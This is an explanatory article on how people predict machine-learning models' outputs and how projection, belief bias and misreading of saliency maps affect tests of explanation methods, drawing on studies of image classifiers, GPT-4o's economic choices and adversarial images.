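# Why people mispredict machine-learning models, and what this does to tests of explanations

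## What does it mean to predict a model's output, and how is it measured?

A machine-learning model is a computer program that uses a rule learned from data to turn an input, such as a photograph or a loan application, into an output, such as a label or a price. Nobody writes the rule by hand, and in a large model it involves too many numbers for anyone to read. The field of explainable AI tries to make such models understandable, often by explaining what led to a particular output. A common way to test these explanations is to ask people to predict the model's output, because someone who has learned how the model works should be better at predicting what it will do. But people bring their own answers, reading habits and shortcuts to this task, and their predictions differ from the model's behaviour in regular ways. These errors can change which explanation method appears to work.

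### One trial

In *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (Yang, Vong and colleagues, 2021), participants predict which of two labels an image classifier will choose for a photograph. The instructions call the classifier "the robot" and warn that it sometimes makes mistakes. In some versions of the task, participants also see an explanation, such as shading that marks the parts of the picture that most influenced the classifier's answer. One photograph shows a barn with a weathervane, and the labels are "Barn" and "Flagpole". The classifier chose "Flagpole", so that is the correct prediction, even though the picture shows a barn.

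The correct answer for an input is its ground truth. It can differ from the model's output, and both can differ from what the participant believes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) separate the three in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. A participant reads the description of a New York apartment, guesses what price a model will predict for it, sees the model's prediction, and then estimates what the apartment actually sold for. One apartment has one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model adds $350,000 for every bathroom, so its price is far too high. A participant who understands this should guess a high price for the model's prediction and a lower one for the actual sale. The researchers invented this apartment, so it has no true price, but the question of what the model will predict for it still has a definite answer.

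### Forward and counterfactual prediction

The test goes back to Doshi-Velez and Kim's *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017). They complained that interpretability research relied on "you'll know it when you see it", and they sorted evaluations by how much people are involved. One kind tests explanations with doctors or other specialists doing their real work, which is expensive. Another computes some property of the explanation, such as its brevity, and involves nobody. The middle kind gives ordinary people a simplified task, and suits a researcher who wants to know whether an explanation is good in general rather than for a particular use.

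Forward simulation is one of the simplified tasks that Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) list for testing explanations. A person receives an input and an explanation and must state the model's output, "regardless of the true output". Doshi-Velez and Kim point to an earlier test of this kind for topic models (programs that sort the words of a document collection into themes), in which people try to tell the model's real output from a corrupted version. González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021) call the task forward prediction in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*.

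Counterfactual simulation, also on the list, has since changed meaning. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's version, a person sees an input, an output and an explanation, and says what would have to change in the input for the model to give a different output. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, edited the input themselves and asked people to predict the model's output on the edited version after seeing its output on the original. They did this because it is easier to do at scale than collecting changes that people come up with themselves. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) keeps the original definition, but recent work on language models generally uses counterfactual prediction in Hase and Bansal's sense.

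One of their items is a line from a film review: "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two." The model, which sorts reviews into positive and negative, had labelled it positive. The edited line reads "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two", and the participant must say whether the label stays the same. (It does. The English of such edits is often odd, as Hase and Bansal admit, but the model will do something with them all the same.)

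Let M be the model, x an input and e an explanation. In forward prediction, the predictor is given x and e and predicts M(x). In counterfactual prediction, the predictor is given x, M(x), e and a changed input x′, and predicts M(x′). *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses counterfactual prediction in its tests of language models, where x is a text with a question about it and x′ is the same text with a different question. The predictor predicts M(x′) once without e and once with it.

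In forward prediction, the explanation may contain the output that the person is asked to predict, a problem that counterfactual prediction largely avoids. LIME, a widely used explanation method, displays an estimate of the model's output, so anyone who sees a LIME explanation for the input in question can copy the answer from it. This is called leakage, and a person who answers correctly because of it need not have learned anything about the model. Hase and Bansal avoided leakage in their forward tests by explaining some inputs and asking about others. In a counterfactual trial, the person already knows the original output, and an explanation of that output does not usually contain the answer for the changed input.

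Both tasks measure simulatability, which is how well someone can predict a model's outputs, usually with the help of an explanation. The word used to have a stricter meaning. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) called a model simulatable if a person could take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the output. No large neural network could pass this test, and Lipton pointed out that a long enough list of rules or a deep enough decision tree would fail too. In the later sense, the person only has to arrive at the model's answer. Any model can therefore be tested, but a person can succeed for reasons unrelated to how the model works.

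### Saliency maps, feature weights and self-explanations

Many of the explanations in these studies are feature attributions, which score each part of the input for its influence on the output. A saliency map is a feature attribution shown as colour or shading over an image or text. *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (Yang, Folke and Shafto, 2022) defines the map for a photograph as a grid of the same size, in which each pixel has a number between 0 and 1 for its importance in the model's assigning the picture to a given class. One photograph can therefore have different maps for "barn" and "flagpole". A researcher can make such a map by repeatedly hiding random parts of the picture and recording the model's confidence in the class each time. On the barn photograph, the shading gives the building less weight than the weathervane, a hint that the model's output may be something other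 than "Barn".

Feature weights in a table do the same job for inputs that consist of named quantities. The apartment model is a linear regression, which multiplies each feature by a fixed number and adds up the results. Some participants see a table of those numbers, including the $350,000 per bathroom. The table fully specifies the model, so they could in principle calculate the model's predicted price by hand. LIME produces a similar-looking table for nonlinear models by fitting a small linear model to the original model's outputs on many variations of one input. For the film review, it gives "funny" and "moment" positive weights and "sucks" a negative weight of 0.23. Those weights approximate the model, at best, for inputs close to that review, so a reader can add them up correctly and still mispredict the model's output.

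A self-explanation is a language model's own account, in words, of why it gave an answer. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) gives the example of a model asked whether a monkey would outlive a human on average. The model's explanation mentions a human lifespan of about 80 years and concludes that the monkey would not. A reader might gather from this that the model compares typical lifespans, and might then predict its answer about a tortoise. The model may write out steps before its final answer (reasoning text), or it may answer first and justify the answer afterwards. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) includes both forms. Neither form provides a table of scores, and the reader has to decide what the words imply about other questions.

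### Match rate

The usual score is the match rate, the share of cases in which the person's prediction equals the model's output. Over N trials, with p for the person's prediction on each trial,

match rate = (number of trials on which p = M(x)) / N.

This formula does not use the ground truth. Replacing M(x) with the ground truth would instead measure the person's accuracy at the underlying task. Someone who is excellent at recognising barns can still be poor at predicting the classifier's output.

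The match rate has several names in the literature. Yang, Folke and Shafto call it fidelity, an awkward choice because other researchers use that word for faithfulness or for how well a simplified model mimics a complicated one. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call it forward simulation accuracy in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* uses a similar measure called "precision", which counts only the changed inputs for which the explanation implies an answer, so an explanation that implies very little can still have high precision. When the output is a number, exact matches are too much to expect, so Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues measure the absolute difference between the model's price and the participant's guess.

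A match rate means little without a baseline. Guessing between two labels gives 50 per cent. A more troublesome baseline is a person who ignores the model and always gives the correct answer, because that person's match rate equals the model's accuracy. Hase and Bansal's film-review model is right on about 81 per cent of its test reviews, so a competent reader of English who knew nothing about the model could match it about 81 per cent of the time on a random sample of those reviews. They removed this advantage by choosing items so that the model was wrong on half of them.

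Many studies report a gain, which is the match rate with the explanation minus the match rate without it. A positive gain suggests that the explanation helped people predict the model's output, and a negative gain suggests that it misled them. A gain near zero is harder to interpret because, as Hong and Roth point out, it may only mean that people were already predicting well and had little room to improve.

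### Why researchers ask readers

Researchers can also score an explanation without showing it to anyone. They usually want to measure faithfulness, which is how accurately the explanation reflects what drove the model's output. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes this from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people, and notes that an explanation can have one without the other. When an explanation highlights words by importance score, a typical check is to delete the highest-scoring words and see whether the model's output changes.

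A faithful explanation can still be misunderstood. Suppose the shading on the barn photograph correctly shows that the classifier relied on the weathervane. One participant sees the bright patch, thinks of poles, and answers "Flagpole". Another reflects that weathervanes sit on barns, takes the patch as a sign that the classifier has recognised one, and answers "Barn". Both saw the same map, with the same faithfulness score, so only their predictions reveal that one of them has misunderstood. According to Baer and colleagues, the explanation has to reflect the model, and that accuracy has to carry over into the reader's understanding. A large literature tests the first link, but the second has had far less attention. Prediction tests cover both, which is why Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, speak of evaluating explanations end-to-end.

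The drawback is that a poor match rate doesn't show which step failed. Researchers also dispute whether a good match rate is evidence of faithfulness. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* holds that prediction tasks can test faithfulness and intelligibility together. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) goes further and bases a faithfulness metric for self-explanations on a second model's counterfactual predictions, reasoning that more faithful explanations allow more accurate predictions.

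Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an explanation can improve users' performance without being faithful to the model's reasoning. They imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. The highlighting does not reflect the model's reasoning, but users would do better with it because they could use it to judge when to trust the model. If there are only two possible outputs, a user who knows the correct answer and has noticed the pattern can also predict the model perfectly, by giving the correct answer when words are highlighted and the other answer when punctuation is.

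Real explanations are presumably never this perverse, and a gain in match rate does show that the explanation gave the reader some information about the model's behaviour. For self-explanations, which often can't be checked against a known mechanism, it may be among the better evidence available. But the gain depends on both the explanation and the reader, whereas faithfulness is a property of the explanation alone. Understanding a model might also mean more than being able to predict its output. Baer and colleagues treat prediction as one of several abilities that count as evidence of understanding, along with being able to state the model's rule.

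### Where a prediction can go wrong

A match rate records only the person's final answer, but the person can go wrong at any of three steps before it. First, they assume something about what the model will do, often by projection (supposing that it will decide as they, or people in general, would), and this assumption may be false. Second, they may misread the explanation, for example by taking a colour that stands for weak influence to mean strong influence. Third, they may infer the wrong output from the explanation even if they read it correctly, like the participant who sees that the weathervane mattered most but still answers "Barn".

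## What do people assume a model will do before they see an explanation?

Before they see an explanation, people can predict a model's output only from the input and what they already believe. Many people rely on projection, and He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) describe two forms of it in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*. In anthropomorphic projection, a person expects the model to behave like people on average. In self-projection, they expect it to behave as they would themselves. For example, someone is self-projecting if they give a lot to charity, know that most people don't, and still expect a chatbot to give a lot.

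### Why people might project

People who assume a model will choose as they would are probably carrying over a habit from predicting other people. A quick way to guess what a stranger will do is to imagine being in their place, but the guess then reflects the guesser's own tastes. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), which rebuilds classic psychology experiments as tests for AI agents, describes a 1977 study by Ross and colleagues, in which 504 Stanford undergraduates said what they would do in situations such as being asked to wear a sandwich board. They also estimated what share of their peers would do the same. Students who picked an option estimated that it was more common than students who rejected it did, a pattern psychologists call the false consensus effect. He et al. suggest that people may extend the habit to AI because they think its makers designed it to behave like a human.

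People may also project human traits onto a machine without believing it has them. A line of research known as "computers are social actors" found that people apply social habits to machines they know aren't human.

Or projection may be a fallback. Predicting what a chatbot will do in an unfamiliar problem is hard, and one's own answer is always to hand, so an unsure person may start there and not move far. If this is the main cause, people who use AI a lot should project less, which is something an experiment can check. (Yang, Folke and Shafto build projection into their account of saliency maps: without an explanation, a person expects the classifier to choose as they would.)

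### Belief bias

Psychologists have long studied a related error in the way people judge arguments. Consider two:

- All birds are animals. No animals can fly. Therefore no birds can fly.
- All cats are animals. No animals can fly. Therefore no cats can fly.

Both arguments are logically valid, meaning that the conclusion follows if the premises are true. Yet people call the argument about birds invalid more often. Its conclusion is absurd, while the conclusion about cats is true. The tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable is called belief bias. González and colleagues, who review this literature for researchers in language processing, instead attribute the difference to a less believable premise, but the two arguments share their only false premise.

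A common account attributes belief bias to fast, intuitive thinking that slower analysis could correct but often doesn't. Evans and Curtis-Holmes found in 2005 that time pressure makes people rely more on their prior beliefs. People also seem to reason more carefully about threatening or offensive content than about neutral content. González and colleagues point out that both findings are a problem for tests of explanations, which often recruit online workers, who earn more per hour by hurrying, and show them neutral material such as Wikipedia passages.

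In a prediction task, belief bias and projection can produce the same answer. In the earlier example, the classifier labelled a photograph of a barn with a weathervane "Flagpole". A participant shows belief bias if they see that the shading favours the weathervane but answer "Barn" because the picture plainly shows a barn. A participant is projecting if they answer "Barn" because they would say so themselves and assume that the classifier sees what they see. Only projection can occur before participants see any evidence, because belief bias means letting a belief about the truth override the evidence.

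Researchers who test explanations often use "belief bias" for both errors, and their data can seldom separate the two. In the reading-comprehension study by González and colleagues, for instance, people without explanations tended to give the right answer rather than the model's, which either error could explain. Questions with no right answer make projection easier to isolate, because people can't rely on a belief about the truth.

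### Three hundred people predict GPT-4o

He and his colleagues used questions of this kind. In January 2025 they recruited 300 people in the United States through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. In the first part, each person made choices in nine economic problems, for tokens worth a tenth of a cent each. In the second part, participants learned that an AI chatbot had faced the same problems on behalf of a human user. They read its instructions and predicted its average choice. The second part also included a tenth problem that wasn't in the first. A prediction within 10 per cent of the AI's average earned 100 tokens, or ten cents.

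The chatbot was OpenAI's GPT-4o, though participants didn't know which model it was. The researchers had it state its choice without writing out any reasoning, and averaged its possible answers, weighted by their probabilities.

| Problem | People's own choice (average) | Their prediction for the AI (average) | GPT-4o's choice (average) | Slope of prediction on own choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wager out of 100 tokens: 35% chance of receiving 3 times the stake | 32.0 | 36.5 | 11.8 | 0.37 |
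| Wager out of 200 tokens: 50% chance of receiving 2.5 times the stake | 91.8 | 96.8 | 123.1 | 0.44 |
| Smallest payment in 60 days that beats 150 tokens in 30 days | 300.5 | 282.3 | 174.9 | 0.46 |
| Gift to a stranger out of 100 | 27.3 | 31.7 | 48.9 | 0.35 |
| Gift out of 200 (prediction only) | – | 62.3 | 95.8 | – |
| Gift out of 300 | 80.4 | 90.4 | 142.6 | 0.44 |
| Gift out of 100, recipient gets double | 28.9 | 32.6 | 64.0 | 0.49 |
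| Gift out of 100, recipient gets half | 27.9 | 29.7 | 38.6 | 0.38 |
| Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma (%) | 57.3 | 51.2 | 10.1 | 0.15 |
| Guess two-thirds of the group's average (0 to 100) | 50.7 | 48.6 | 24.1 | 0.40 |

In all nine problems that people also faced themselves, their average prediction of GPT-4o's choice was much closer to the average human choice than to GPT-4o's. He and colleagues score this as 0 when the prediction equals the human average and 1 when it equals GPT-4o's. The scores range from 0.08 to 0.20. For the gift out of 100 tokens, GPT-4o's average was 21.7 tokens from the human average, and people's prediction was 4.4 tokens from it in the same direction. Dividing 4.4 by 21.7 gives the score of 0.20.

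People may simply have guessed the middle of the scale in some problems. The human average in the guessing game, for example, is almost exactly 50. But in the plain gift problems, people predicted that GPT-4o would give away about a third. It gave away about half, so a guess in the middle would have been nearly right.

The last column shows self-projection, measured as the slope between people's own choices and their predictions for the AI. For the gift out of 100, each extra token a person gave away was associated with a prediction 0.35 tokens higher. GPT-4o's average gift was the same whoever was predicting it, so the true slope is zero. The slopes for the wagers and gifts rise to between 0.41 and 0.55 when He and colleagues correct for people's carelessness in their own choices.

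Participants might have repeated remembered answers in the other problems, but they couldn't have done so for the gift out of 200, because none of them had made that choice. Even so, people who had been generous in the other gift problems predicted a more generous AI there too. Their wagers predicted these answers poorly, so a general preference for high numbers can't fully explain the result. People seem to attribute a trait to the AI, such as generosity, and then infer its choices from that trait.

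### A formula for what people expect

He and colleagues combine the two forms of projection in one formula:

perceived AI action = ρ × own choice + (1 − ρ) × average human choice + r × AI bias

Here the AI bias is the AI's actual choice minus the average human choice. The number ρ, between 0 and 1, is the strength of self-projection. The number r, also between 0 and 1, is the share of the AI's bias that people anticipate, so a low r means strong anthropomorphic projection. Someone who makes neither projection has ρ = 0 and r = 1, and the formula then gives the AI's true choice.

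Take invented numbers. A person would give away 10 tokens, people on average give 30, and the AI gives 50, so its bias is 20. With ρ = 0.4 and r = 0.25, the person expects the AI to give

0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 30 + 0.25 × 20 = 4 + 18 + 5 = 27.

They are 23 tokens too low. A generous person who would give 60 expects 24 + 18 + 5 = 47, which is nearly right only because their taste happens to resemble the AI's. Self-projection cancels out when predictions are averaged over everybody, leaving a mean of 30 + 5 = 35, so a researcher who looks only at group averages will miss it completely.

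The formula fits most of the table well but fails on the first wager. GPT-4o staked far less than people did, but people predicted that it would stake slightly more. Their predictions moved away from its actual stake, so no r between 0 and 1 can describe them. The score is still 0.15 because it is calculated from distances, regardless of direction.

Self-projection may also not always be a mistake. For someone with no idea how a chatbot gambles, their own response to the problem is the only evidence they have of how an agent might respond, so it is reasonable to give it some weight. That weight should fall once they learn how people and chatbots generally behave.

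### Other people, other models, more experience

In September 2025, He and colleagues repeated the experiment with 300 new participants, who predicted the average choice of other people instead of an AI's. Projection was about as strong, with the slope for AI averaging 0.87 times the slope for people across the problems. But the average predictions were far more accurate, because projection works reasonably well when other people do resemble the person predicting. Participants predicted that others would give 23.9 tokens out of 100, and the true figure was 20.1.

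Self-projection was not detectably weaker among people who used generative AI at least two days a week or who paid for a subscription, and these people didn't predict GPT-4o's choices more accurately. This is some evidence against the idea that people project because they know little about AI, though the study could have missed a moderate effect of frequent use. Ordinary use of a chatbot may also teach people very little about how it divides money with strangers. Participants who spent longer than usual on a prediction projected slightly less onto the AI, which is similar to the finding on time pressure. However, He and colleagues didn't control how long people took, and they found no such difference when participants predicted other people's choices.

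The size of the anthropomorphic error depends heavily on the model. The researchers gave the same problems to three other models, all from before 2025. When the models could give away up to 100 tokens, GPT-4o-mini gave 31.4, almost exactly what people had predicted for "an AI chatbot". Gemini 1.5 Pro gave 88.9 and Gemini 1.5 Flash gave none. Participants who didn't know which model they were predicting could hardly have predicted all three amounts correctly. The slopes avoid this problem because they compare participants with one another and don't use the AI's choice. He and colleagues therefore expect self-projection to persist across generations of models, while newer models may come closer to what people expect on average.

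Two studies of personal AI agents point to similar overconfidence, although they measured how well people thought an agent served them, not what output they expected. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026), participants helped to build agents to represent them in decisions about household energy. They rated the agents as closer to their own views than an independent check showed. Some preferred the agent's answer to their own and changed their minds to match it. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), people chose between an agent that had read their written instructions and one that had learned from their past choices. Most delegated to the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other. But those who chose the agent with written instructions believed on average that it performed better, when it actually performed worse.

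People do not always expect an AI to resemble them. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025), 72 students played a three-player guessing game, in which the player whose number is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If everyone reasons the game through, everyone chooses zero. The students chose 29 on average against other students and 23 against ChatGPT and Claude. Those who chose zero against the models often cited the models' reasoning ability and, more surprisingly, their willingness to cooperate.

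Both models, old versions even at the time, chose 50. The students apparently expected the machines to be more rational than a person, but these models barely reasoned at all. The mistake didn't hurt the students' chances of winning, because any number below 50 beats two opponents who choose 50. The students' beliefs are inferred from their play, and the game differs from the one He and colleagues used. Still, the result shows that people's ideas about machines can partly replace projection without making their predictions more accurate.

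### When a better-aligned model leaves its user worse off

As He and colleagues prove, bringing an AI closer to what people want can harm users who project their own preferences onto it, because they may then rely on it when they shouldn't.

Suppose a user must choose how much to give to a charity. The right amount depends on how effective the charity is, and finding that out takes effort. The user can do the research, give their usual amount, or let the AI decide. The loss from a wrong gift is the square of the error. Say the usual amount gives an average loss of 100, research takes too much effort to be worthwhile, and everyone has the same preferences, so that only r matters.

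An old AI always gives 21 tokens too many, a loss of 441. With r = 0.5, the user expects it to give only 10.5 too many, a loss of about 110. Giving the usual amount loses 100, so the user sensibly does that instead. An improved version gives 19 too many. The user now expects an error of 9.5 and a loss of about 90, so they delegate and lose 361. Someone who understood the bias would have delegated to neither version and lost 100 both times.

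Self-projection can also leave people with more unusual tastes better off than people closer to the average. Suppose the AI now always chooses what is best for the average person. A user with ρ = 0.4 whose ideal gift is 15 tokens from the average expects the AI to miss their ideal by 9, for a loss of 81, so they delegate and lose 225. A user with the same ρ whose ideal is 20 tokens from the average expects to lose 144 by delegating, so they keep the decision and lose only 100, because they can see that the AI won't suit them.

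These results are about a model of users. Nobody in the experiment delegated a decision, so we don't know how often real people fall into such traps.

### Why predicting one's own answer often works

When questions have right answers, people can often predict a model correctly by assuming it will answer as they would. Suppose a person labels 95 per cent of pictures correctly, a model labels 80 per cent correctly, and their errors are independent. Both are right on 0.95 × 0.80 = 76 per cent of the pictures, so a person who always predicts their own answer matches the model at least that often. If there are only two possible labels, they also match whenever both are wrong, which adds 0.05 × 0.20 = 1 per cent.

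That 1 per cent means that, in a hundred pictures, the person foresees only one of the model's 20 mistakes. Telling them that the model is only 80 per cent accurate wouldn't help much. With two labels, predicting a mistake improves their expected score only on a picture that the model is more likely than not to get wrong, and they would have to know which pictures those are.

In practice, a person's errors are seldom independent of a model's, because some inputs, such as blurred photographs, are hard for both. At the other extreme, the person errs only where the model does and gives the same wrong answer. Their match rate is then 85 per cent, and they foresee five of the model's 20 mistakes. How well people can predict a model's mistakes from their own perception therefore depends on how often they and the model make the same mistakes.

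### Can people foresee bizarre mistakes?

Adversarial images are pictures made to cause a classifier to go wrong. Some are meaningless patterns that the classifier confidently labels as a familiar object, and others are ordinary pictures with small changes. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) found that people could often guess the machine's label, even though these images seem the least likely to allow projection to work.

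In Zhou and Firestone's first experiment, people saw 48 patterns that had fooled AlexNet, a well-known image classifier. For each pattern, they chose between AlexNet's label and a label drawn at random from the other patterns. The instructions described a machine that sometimes "gives surprising answers" (Zhou and Firestone, 2018, preprint). People picked the machine's label 74 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. When people chose from all 48 labels, 88 per cent of participants beat chance.

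The experiment that best supports projection didn't mention the machine. Zhou and Firestone showed another group the same patterns and 48 labels and asked, "What is this?" Agreement with AlexNet hardly changed. People give about the same answers whether they try to think like the machine or just say what they see, so they don't need special insight into machines to guess correctly.

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, object that these results exaggerate the agreement. With 48 labels and 48 images, a participant would match the machine about once by chance, so anyone with two matches counts as agreeing with it. About 45 per cent of blindfolded participants would also count as agreeing. The average participant matched AlexNet on 10 per cent of the images, against 2 per cent by chance, and none of the 335 people in the two experiments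 with 48 labels matched it on half of them.

Dujmović and colleagues then changed the incorrect labels that people could choose from. One image contains a fluorescent orange curve, and AlexNet labels it "Volcano". That label seems a good guess when the alternatives are random, but much less so when they are "Lighter", "Missile" and "Table lamp", which can all have a glowing orange curve. Across ten such images with four options each, people chose the machine's label 49.8 per cent of the time when the other labels were random and 28.5 per cent when they were plausible, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The researchers also generated their own images, which looked like television static, and people agreed with the machine on these no more often than expected by chance.

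The two sides disagree mainly about whether such networks resemble human vision, but their results about prediction are compatible. People can see colours and shapes that the classifier also responds to, so they can rule out unlikely labels, but they can rarely tell which of several plausible labels it will choose. Zhou and Firestone themselves doubt that people could name the machine's label without some idea of the options.

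In an ordinary prediction task, the correct answer is on the list, and a person who projects will usually choose it. Neither set of experiments reproduces this situation. The meaningless patterns have no correct label. When Zhou and Firestone used altered handwritten digits, they told people to choose a digit other than the one they first saw, and even so the average agreement was only 16 per cent, against 11 per cent by chance.

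## How does an explanation change a person's prediction?

An explanation can correct projection, but how far it shifts a person's prediction, and towards which label, depends on how they interpret it. Yang, Folke and Shafto propose a mathematical theory of this for saliency maps. In their theory, a person looks at the map's shading, imagines what they would have shaded themselves for each possible label, and leans towards the label whose imagined shading most resembles the map.

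### The map you would have drawn

The theory uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence. Let c be a label, x the photograph and e the saliency map. Before seeing the map, the reader believes with probability P(c | x) that the classifier will choose c. This is the prior, and it reflects projection. After seeing the map, the reader holds the posterior belief

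P(c | e, x) = p(e | c, x) × P(c | x) / Σ p(e | c′, x) × P(c′ | x).

The sum runs over all the labels on offer, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

The remaining term, p(e | c, x), is the likelihood, which is normally the probability of this map if the classifier output c. In this theory, the reader instead judges how likely they would be to produce the map themselves as their reason for choosing c. People therefore project twice, expecting the classifier to give their own answer and its reasons to look like their own.

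The theory calculates the likelihood from the similarity between the classifier's map and the reader's:

likelihood = λ × exp(−λ × (1 − similarity)).

A perfect match has a similarity of 1 and the highest likelihood. As the maps become less alike, the likelihood falls exponentially, and a larger λ makes it fall faster. This curve comes from the psychologist Roger Shepard, who showed in 1987 that people's readiness to treat a new thing like a familiar one falls in roughly this way as the two become less alike. λ is the only number the researchers have to fit to people's answers.

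For similarity they use cosine similarity. If eᵢ is the brightness of pixel i in the classifier's map and dᵢ its brightness in the reader's,

similarity = Σ eᵢdᵢ / (√Σeᵢ² × √Σdᵢ²).

The numerator is large when the two maps are bright in the same places, and the denominator corrects for each map's total brightness. Brightness is never negative, so the result lies between 0 (no overlap) and 1 (the same pattern).

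### From toaster to quill

In one of the study's trials the labels were "Toaster" and "Quill", and the classifier had chosen "Quill". Take invented numbers for a person who sees this photograph. Their prior is 0.8 for toaster and 0.2 for quill. The classifier's map has a similarity of 0.2 to the map they would draw for a toaster and 0.7 to the one they would draw for a quill. With λ = 4, the likelihoods are

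toaster: 4 × exp(−4 × 0.8) = 0.163

quill: 4 × exp(−4 × 0.3) = 1.205

and the posterior for toaster is

0.8 × 0.163 / (0.8 × 0.163 + 0.2 × 1.205) = 0.35.

The person now answers "Quill" and is right.

With only two labels, the calculation is shorter in odds. The person starts with odds of 4 to 1 on toaster. The map multiplies these by exp(4 × (0.2 − 0.7)), or about 0.135, which gives odds of 0.54 to 1. Only the difference between the two similarities matters, so a map that resembles both drawings equally, or resembles neither, leaves the odds unchanged.

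The multiplier also doesn't depend on the prior. If someone was 95 per cent sure of "Toaster", this map would lower their confidence to 72 per cent, and they would give the same answer as before. With λ = 4, no map can multiply the odds by more than about 55, so no map can change the answer of someone who is more than about 98 per cent sure. A person who keeps their answer therefore hasn't necessarily misread or ignored the map.

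The theory can also explain how two people can draw opposite conclusions from the same map, as in the earlier example of the barn that the classifier labelled "Flagpole". Suppose the photograph has only four patches (weathervane, roof, wall and sky), and the classifier's map gives them brightnesses of 1, 0.2, 0 and 0. To justify "Flagpole", both people would mark only the weathervane, which gives a similarity of 0.98 to the classifier's map. To justify "Barn", the first person would mark the roof and the wall, which gives a similarity of 0.14. The second thinks of a weathervane as part of a barn and would mark it too, which gives 0.68. If both start out 80 per cent sure of "Barn" and λ is 4, the first ends at 12 per cent and predicts "Flagpole", while the second ends at 55 per cent and still predicts "Barn".

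### Eighty-nine photographs

Yang, Folke and Shafto registered their hypotheses in advance and tested the theory on ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. They chose 89 photographs, 59 of which the classifier had misclassified. On each trial, participants predicted whether the classifier had chosen the correct label or one other label. When the classifier was wrong, the other label was its actual answer. When it was right, the other label was the category it most often confused with the correct one.

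A control group of 41 people made these predictions without an explanation, and their answers supplied the prior for each photograph. Another 46 people also saw the saliency maps, and the theory had to reproduce their answers. A further 137 people marked the parts of each photograph that mattered for a label, to show what maps people would draw themselves. The researchers averaged these drawings and calculated how similar each average was to the classifier's map.

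The drawings are the weakest part of the design. For the correct label, the instructions told people simply to enclose the object, but for the other label they told people to enclose what they believed "the robot attended to". The first task asks for an outline and the second for a guess about a machine. The researchers also dropped people whose drawings were far from the average, on the view that they weren't paying attention. This removed 95 of the 160 people who drew for the correct labels, possibly including some who honestly disagreed about what belongs to a barn. (The registered rule was stricter and would have removed 82 per cent of that group. The results are much the same under either rule.)

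People in the control group chose the correct label 73 per cent of the time, although the classifier had chosen it for only a third of the photographs. The maps then changed the match rate as follows:

| Photographs | Match rate without map | Match rate with map | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier wrong (59) | 0.33 | 0.47 | +0.14 |
| Classifier right (30) | 0.86 | 0.83 | −0.03 |
| All (89) | 0.51 | 0.59 | +0.08 |

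In the regression behind these figures, a map raises the match rate by 0.14 (standard error 0.03) when the classifier is wrong, and its effect is 0.17 lower (standard error 0.05) when the classifier is right. The gain on errors is clear, but even with a map people foresaw fewer than half of the classifier's errors. The effect also varied a lot between photographs, and the match rate fell on 33 of the 89.

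The theory reproduces this pattern well. It predicts a gain of 0.12 on errors and a loss of 0.02 on correct answers, even though its formula doesn't include whether the classifier was right. Across the photographs, its predicted match rates have a rank correlation of 0.86 with the real ones, where 1 would mean an identical ordering.

That correlation, which was not among the registered tests, makes the theory look better than it is. The prior comes from the control group's answers about the same photographs, and a photograph that misleads nearly everyone without a map will probably mislead many people with one. A better test is to remove the step that uses the map and see how much worse the predictions become. When Yang, Folke and Shafto did this, the average squared error rose by 0.014 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.004 to 0.024). The average and spread of the changes they report imply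 that the theory's predictions typically miss by about 19 percentage points without this step and 15 with it. Some of those 15 points must be chance, because only about 45 people in each group judged each photograph.

They also tried less plausible versions of the comparison. Adding up the differences pixel by pixel, instead of using cosine similarity, raised the squared error by 0.005. Replacing the exponential with a curve that doesn't fall steadily raised it by 0.015, so that version did no better than ignoring the map.

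### Do maps inform people or only make them doubt?

These alternatives leave out the person who trusts the classifier less after seeing odd shading. That person would predict more errors without learning anything about which photographs the classifier gets wrong.

The data don't firmly rule this out. With maps, people chose the correct label 10 percentage points less often on average. A theory that left out the map's content and lowered the predicted share of people choosing the correct label by 10 points every time would reduce the squared error by about 0.011, compared with 0.014 for the full theory. But it would predict the same drop everywhere, and the actual drop was 14 points when the classifier was wrong and 3 points when it was right. This difference is about twice its standard error, so the maps probably did give people some idea of when to doubt the classifier.

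An earlier and larger study gives less support for this. Yang and colleagues (2021) asked 631 people to predict a classifier's answers on 150 photographs each, 100 of which it had got wrong. They chose explanations using Bayesian Teaching, which simulates a learner and picks what would lead that learner to the classifier's answer. This method produced the saliency maps and, for some participants, example photographs from the two categories. People who saw maps and helpful examples predicted 44.0 per cent of the classifier's errors, compared with 32.5 per cent for people who saw no explanation. But they predicted 78.9 per cent of its correct answers, compared with 85.3 per cent for those without an explanation.

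These explanations cut the odds of choosing the correct label by 39 per cent when the classifier was wrong and by 35 per cent when it was right. A general doubt about the classifier would produce nearly the same result. Averaged over all versions of the task, maps cut the odds by 35 per cent when the classifier was wrong and by 43 per cent when it was right, so if anything they raised doubt more when the classifier was right. Yang and colleagues say that the maps "encourage participants to consider that the AI classifier might be mistaken".

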